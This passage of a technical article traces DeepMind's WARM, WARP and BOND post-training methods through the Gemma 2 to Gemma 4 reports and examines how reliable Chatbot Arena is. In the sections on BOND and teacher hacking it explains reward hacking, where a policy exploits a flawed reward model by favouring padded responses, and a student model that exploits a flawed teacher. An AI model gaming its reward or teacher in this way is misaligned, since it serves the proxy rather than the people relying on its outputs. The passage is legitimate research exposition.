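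Google DeepMind briefly mentions merging twice in the Gemma 2 report. The team says that they "average the models obtained after each phase" to improve overall performance. They also say, citing WARP, that they averaged models from pipeline runs with different hyperparameters (training settings). In the first version, dated June 27, 2024, they wrote "experiments" instead of referring to the pipeline, so the later wording suggests that the team repeated more of post-training for each model.

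| Part of WARP | Gemma 2's published recipe |
|---|---|
| Moving average of the policy as the KL anchor | No mention |
| Merging of separate runs | Yes, with different hyperparameters |
| Spherical interpolation | "Average," with no formula |
| Interpolation back toward the starting model | No clear mention |
| Repeated rounds | No mention |

The phrase "after each phase" could mean that the team merged several SFT models and later several RLHF models, or that they averaged an SFT model with an RLHF model, which would resemble WARP's third stage. The models also varied for a different reason than in the main WARP experiments, which changed only the order of the prompts. The citation therefore shows that Gemma 2 used merging of the kind in WARP's second stage, but not that it used the whole procedure.

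The credits connect Gemma 2 to WARP more closely than the two sentences on merging do. Google DeepMind lists Ramé and six of his WARP co-authors (Ferret, Vieillard, Hussenot, Sessa, Girgin and Bachem) as core contributors, and another co-author, Dadashi, as a technical lead. The people who developed WARP could therefore have applied any part of it, whether or not the team described it.

### Gemma 2's results and the missing comparison

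Gemma 2 did well on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between responses from two anonymous models. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 1218, 12 points above Llama 3 70B, a Meta model more than twice its size. On Arena's Elo scale, a 12-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 1187, about the same as an early version of GPT-4. The four open models that ranked above the largest Gemma 2 were all bigger.

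Google DeepMind also had people hold conversations with the models in 500 scenarios, averaging 8.4 user turns, and rate them from 1 to 5.

| Model | User satisfaction | Goal achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.20 | 4.24 |

The gain from 3.32 to 4.20 is between models of very different sizes. But the 2-billion-parameter model also scored higher than the older 7-billion-parameter one, so size cannot explain all of the improvement.

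None of these results can be credited to merging, because the team published no comparison between a merged model and the separate models that went into it. Their ablations, which change one part of a system to measure its effect, cover distillation, architecture and prompt formatting. Distillation during pre-training raised a small model's average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models had this advantage over the 27-billion-parameter model. All three had a new architecture, new post-training data and the new reward model. The reward model's focus on conversation is an obvious alternative explanation for the better multi-turn ratings.

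Gemma 2's Arena scores are also harder to interpret because its post-training used prompts, but not answers, from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a dataset collected on the Arena makers' own website. It contains one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023, some from Arena's side-by-side comparisons and others from ordinary chats with a single model. The dataset has no user votes, so Gemma 2 could not learn from it which responses Arena users preferred, but it could still be trained on the kinds of requests they make, many of them about coding. This probably helped its Arena score, but Google DeepMind published no results for a model trained without those prompts.

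## 2025 and 2026: the combined recipe of Gemma 3 and what followed

Google DeepMind released Gemma 3 in March 2025, in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two steps of post-training: distillation from a large, already post-trained teacher model, then reinforcement learning with "improved versions" of WARM, WARP and BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), three methods from papers Ramé co-wrote.

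The Gemma 3 technical report ties Gemma to Ramé's work more firmly than anything published about Gemma 2. The team names WARM twice, the second time to explain that the policy learned from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Two other kinds of reward came from running the model's code and checking its math answers against known solutions, so they needed no reward models to average.

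Ramé is one of 16 core contributors listed as co-first authors. Five of the others (Ferret, Vieillard, Cideron, Sarah Perrin and Sabela Ramos) also worked on BOND.

### BOND: learning to match the best of N responses

Best-of-$N$ sampling, which the WARM team used to test reward models, produces good responses but takes $N$ times the computation per prompt. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) proposed training the policy to produce such responses in one attempt.

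They first worked out the distribution that the policy should match. Let $p_{\le}(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the original model scores no higher than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-$N$ returns $y$ when none of the $N$ samples beats it and at least one of them is $y$ itself. If no two different responses have the same score, the probability of this is

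$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = p_{\le}(y)^N - p_{<}(y)^N.$$

The earlier example of the evasive, concise and padded responses shows the effect. The reward model there wrongly ranks the padded response first.

| N | Evasive | Concise | Padded | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 25% | 65% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 6% | 75% | 19% | 0.79 |
| 16 | under 1% | 44% | 56% | 0.55 |
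| 64 | under 1% | 4% | 96% | 0.23 |

As $N$ grows, quality rises and then falls, as it did when the KL penalty weakened. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-$N$ is exactly the optimal policy under the standard RLHF objective with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, provided that the reward is $\log p_{\le}(y)$ plus a small correction for repeated samples. A larger $N$ therefore means a weaker penalty, so BOND does not remove the danger of reward hacking.

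The substitute reward depends only on how responses rank. If the reward model gave the padded response 200 points instead of 2, nothing in the table would change, whereas ordinary RLHF would push the model much harder toward that response. The logarithm also penalizes bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones. A response at the median gets −0.69, one at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, and the best possible gets 0. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make BOND more resistant to reward hacking.

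BOND needs a measure of the gap between the policy and the best-of-$N$ distribution, and KL divergence gives different results in its two directions. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\|\pi)$ amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-$N$ responses and can leave the policy spread too widely. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{BoN}})$ works like reinforcement learning and can make the policy collapse onto a few responses. BOND uses a weighted sum of the two, the Jeffreys divergence. In a summarization test with small T5 models, an equal mix reduced both divergences.

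### J-BOND and the moving anchor

Large values of $N$ require a lot of computation even during training. But picking the best of two responses, when each is already the best of two, gives the best of four, and ten rounds of best-of-two selection give the best of 1,024. The policy can therefore learn to match the best of two responses from an anchor model. The anchor is then updated to the improved policy, and the process repeats.

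J-BOND, the practical version, does this continuously. For each prompt, the policy generates one response and the anchor generates two. Training then has four parts:

1. The policy imitates the better of the two anchor responses.
2. The policy's own response gets a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. Reinforcement learning uses this reward together with a KL penalty toward the anchor.
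3. An optional extra KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the anchor.
4. The anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the policy's.

The number 16 makes the crude reward correct on average for a median response. A median response has a one-in-four chance of losing to both anchor responses, so its average reward is a quarter of −log 16, or −log 2, which is the value BOND assigns to the median.

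The last part is the same moving average as in WARP's first stage, but the main J-BOND experiments used a rate of 2% per step instead of WARP's 1%. On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared the moving average with an anchor that was reset to the current policy every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both, but KL grew much less with the moving average.

They also compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE at four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND achieved higher reward at the same KL than REINFORCE did at any of the four strengths, and it did not require choosing a penalty strength in advance. Because success was measured by the reward model's own score, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain was real improvement.

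According to BOND, by Sessa and colleagues, Google used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 and the related RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 1.1 therefore already had a moving anchor, which may explain why the WARP policy trained with only a moving anchor did no better than Gemma 1.1. Gemma 2's RLHF algorithm was similar to Gemma 1.1's, so it was probably related to J-BOND and probably had a moving anchor too, although the Gemma 2 team mentions neither.

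### How the three methods could fit together

WARM, WARP and BOND apply to different parts of RLHF, and Sessa and colleagues call BOND complementary to the other two. WARM uses extra compute to train several reward models, WARP to train several policies, and BOND to generate several responses. A pipeline could combine all three. After distillation, the team would train several reward models on human preferences and average them. It would then start several J-BOND runs from the distilled model, using the averaged reward model to score conversation and automatic checks to score math and code. Finally, it would merge the resulting policies and perhaps start another round from a point between the merged policy and the distilled model.

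This is a reconstruction. The Gemma Team does not specify the order of the steps, the number of reward models or policies, the merging formula, the number of rounds, or how it combined the different rewards. It also does not explain what it improved in each method.

BOND in particular would need some adjustment for math and code, where responses are often simply right or wrong. J-BOND's published rule penalizes a wrong answer only when both anchor responses are right. On hard problems, both would seldom be right, so most wrong answers there would not be penalized. The policy would still learn by imitating any correct anchor response.

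### Gemma 3's results and the missing ablation

The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did much better than the Gemma 2 model of the same size on most benchmarks. The team also tested both models before post-training, so the results show roughly which stage of training produced the gains.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B, pre-trained | Gemma 3 27B, pre-trained | Gemma 2 27B, final | Gemma 3 27B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
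| MATH | 42.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 74.6 | 82.6 | 91.1 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 51.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 87.8 |
| MBPP (coding) | 60.8 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 49.4 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 24.3 | 34.3 | 42.4 |

The pre-trained and final models were tested under different settings, so the gaps between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at each stage are more informative than the scores themselves. On HumanEval, Gemma 3 was slightly behind Gemma 2 before post-training and 36 points ahead after it. On MATH, its lead grew from 8 points to 33. Better pre-training may have prepared Gemma 3 to gain more from post-training, but these figures are good evidence that the new post-training mattered a great deal.

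Other results were less dramatic. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose by similar amounts in the main results (20.4 to 29.7) and the appendix (29.0 to 39.0), despite the different starting scores. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, slipped from 91.1 to 90.4. The Chatbot Arena score rose from 1220 to 1338, and a lead of 118 points corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons. The new score put Gemma 3 above the much larger DeepSeek-V3, at 1318.

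It is much harder to say which part of post-training was responsible. The new recipe combined changes to BOND, WARM and WARP with a different form of distillation, additional rewards, and carefully filtered data. Outside post-training, the team changed the attention layers and the tokenizer, added images and more multilingual text, trained the largest model on 14 trillion tokens, and extended the context to 128,000 tokens.

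The team's ablations cover attention, long context, the size of the pre-training teacher, and image processing. None removes merging, replaces the averaged reward model with a single one, or compares BOND with another algorithm. The pattern of gains is only weak evidence of what each method contributed. Some of the largest gains were in math, where the policy could learn from automatic checks and a strong teacher, so averaged reward models are unlikely to be their main cause. Averaging reward models may have helped more with conversation, which Arena measures.

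### Chatbot Arena as evidence

A month after Gemma 3's release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) challenged Arena's reliability. It analyzed two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good.

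Their second objection was that Google had received an estimated 19.2% of Arena's data from comparisons involving its models, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A company can use this data to train its models for the requests and preferences of Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

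Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though others are from universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, also became suspicious when a Gemini model took first place by a wide margin but did worse than he expected when he used it.

Arena disputed much of the analysis. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that the training experiment did not show a gain on Arena itself, because the experiment used ArenaHard, which has only 500 prompts and a language model as its judge. Arena said any developer may test multiple variants, and it promised to mark scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten in parallel.

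The software developer Simon Willison found Arena's first, shorter reply disappointing because it did not address developers' ability to submit dozens of models and publish only the best one. Singh and colleagues stood by their findings in a presentation at NeurIPS later that year. Those findings included an experiment in which identical copies of a model received different scores. Arena had already replied that the difference in one example, 1069 against 1054, was within the margin of error.

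Private testing is the lesser concern for Gemma 3. In TechCrunch's April 2025 story *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark*, a Google DeepMind researcher said that the Gemma team had sent only one model for testing before release. Even with 50 variants, private testing would account for less than a tenth of the 118-point rise, by Arena's figure. The published score was preliminary, but Gemma 3 27B still had 1366 points in June 2026, with a margin of error of 4. Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the early result was a fluke.

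Training on Arena-like data is harder to rule out. The Gemma 2 team used prompts from an Arena dataset, and the Gemma 3 team does not list its post-training prompts. The Arena score is therefore good evidence that Arena's users preferred Gemma 3, but weaker evidence that it converses better in general. The gains on MATH and HumanEval do not depend on Arena.

### Distillation and teacher hacking

On Bluesky in 2025, Ramé described post-training as essentially distillation followed by reinforcement learning. He said Gemma 3 scaled up post-training, with new strategies for distillation, reinforcement learning and merging. He also posted a hiring call for work on diversity in reinforcement learning, a subject close to his thesis topic.

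Ramé also announced a paper that year on a risk in the first of the two steps. A teacher model, like a reward model, only approximates good behavior, so a student might learn to exploit its flaws. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking. The student moves closer to the teacher while moving away from the behavior the teacher was meant to represent. Ramé is the sixth of the paper's seven authors.

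Suppose the ideal probability of some phrase is 70%, the teacher gives it 90%, and the student starts at 50%. As the student moves toward the teacher, it gets closer to the ideal until it reaches 70%, then moves away from it. In teacher hacking, the student's imitation of the teacher keeps improving on new prompts as well as on its training prompts, whereas in ordinary overfitting the student imitates the teacher well on its training prompts but badly on new ones.

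The team could not measure the distance to ideal behavior directly, so they used a third model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as an "oracle" to represent ideal behavior. They fine-tuned a teacher and a smaller student on a limited set of the oracle's responses, then distilled the teacher into the student using a much larger set of prompts. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million parameters, the student had 250 million, and the task was summarizing news articles. Other experiments covered translation and general instructions.

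When the student trained for 50 passes over one fixed set of teacher responses, its distance to the oracle fell and then rose, while its distance to the teacher kept falling. The distance to the oracle did not rise when every pass used new responses, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Reusing the same responses thus seems to do more harm than imitating the teacher.

Tiapkin and colleagues found several remedies for cases where generating new responses throughout training costs too much:

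- Stopping after one to three passes over the data avoided the problem.
- With a fixed number of responses, it was better to have one response each for many prompts than several each for fewer prompts. The less varied data looked just as good when measured against the teacher but gave worse results against the oracle.
- With a fixed set of prompts, two or three responses per prompt worked better than one.

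They also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that developers can check without an oracle. With new responses, the distance to the teacher fell in a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. Teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

The models were small by the standards of 2025, and an oracle that is also a T5 model may be easier for other T5 models to imitate than people are. Still, the results support the kind of distillation Gemma 2 used, in which the student trains on its own responses. The Gemma 3 team cites the same approach for its "improved" distillation but doesn't give the number of passes or the source of the responses.

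### Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 and published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* in July. The team describes its post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with the significant addition of a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The team does not mention WARM, WARP or BOND in the text or the reference list. It cites the Gemma 3 report, so some version of the three methods probably remained in use, but it does not confirm this for any of them. Several of the methods' developers, including Ramé, Ferret, Sessa and Vieillard, are core contributors.

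The effect of merging is even harder to judge from Gemma 4's results than from Gemma 3's. The 31-billion-parameter model scored 1451 on Arena in June 2026, 85 points above Gemma 3 27B. It scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 80.0% on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.8% and 29.1% for Gemma 3 27B. The thinking mode is an obvious explanation for much of the gain in math and coding, and the team again published no ablation of post-training.

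By 2026, other developers had adopted a different way of combining separately trained models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a common recipe: developers train a specialist for each domain with SFT and reinforcement learning, then distill all the specialists into one general student. Distillation comes after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the order in Ramé's summary. Like merging, this recipe aims to put what several models have learned into one, but it uses the models' outputs instead of their weights. The specialists therefore don't have to be close enough in weight space to average, but the student needs a further round of training that weight averaging avoids.
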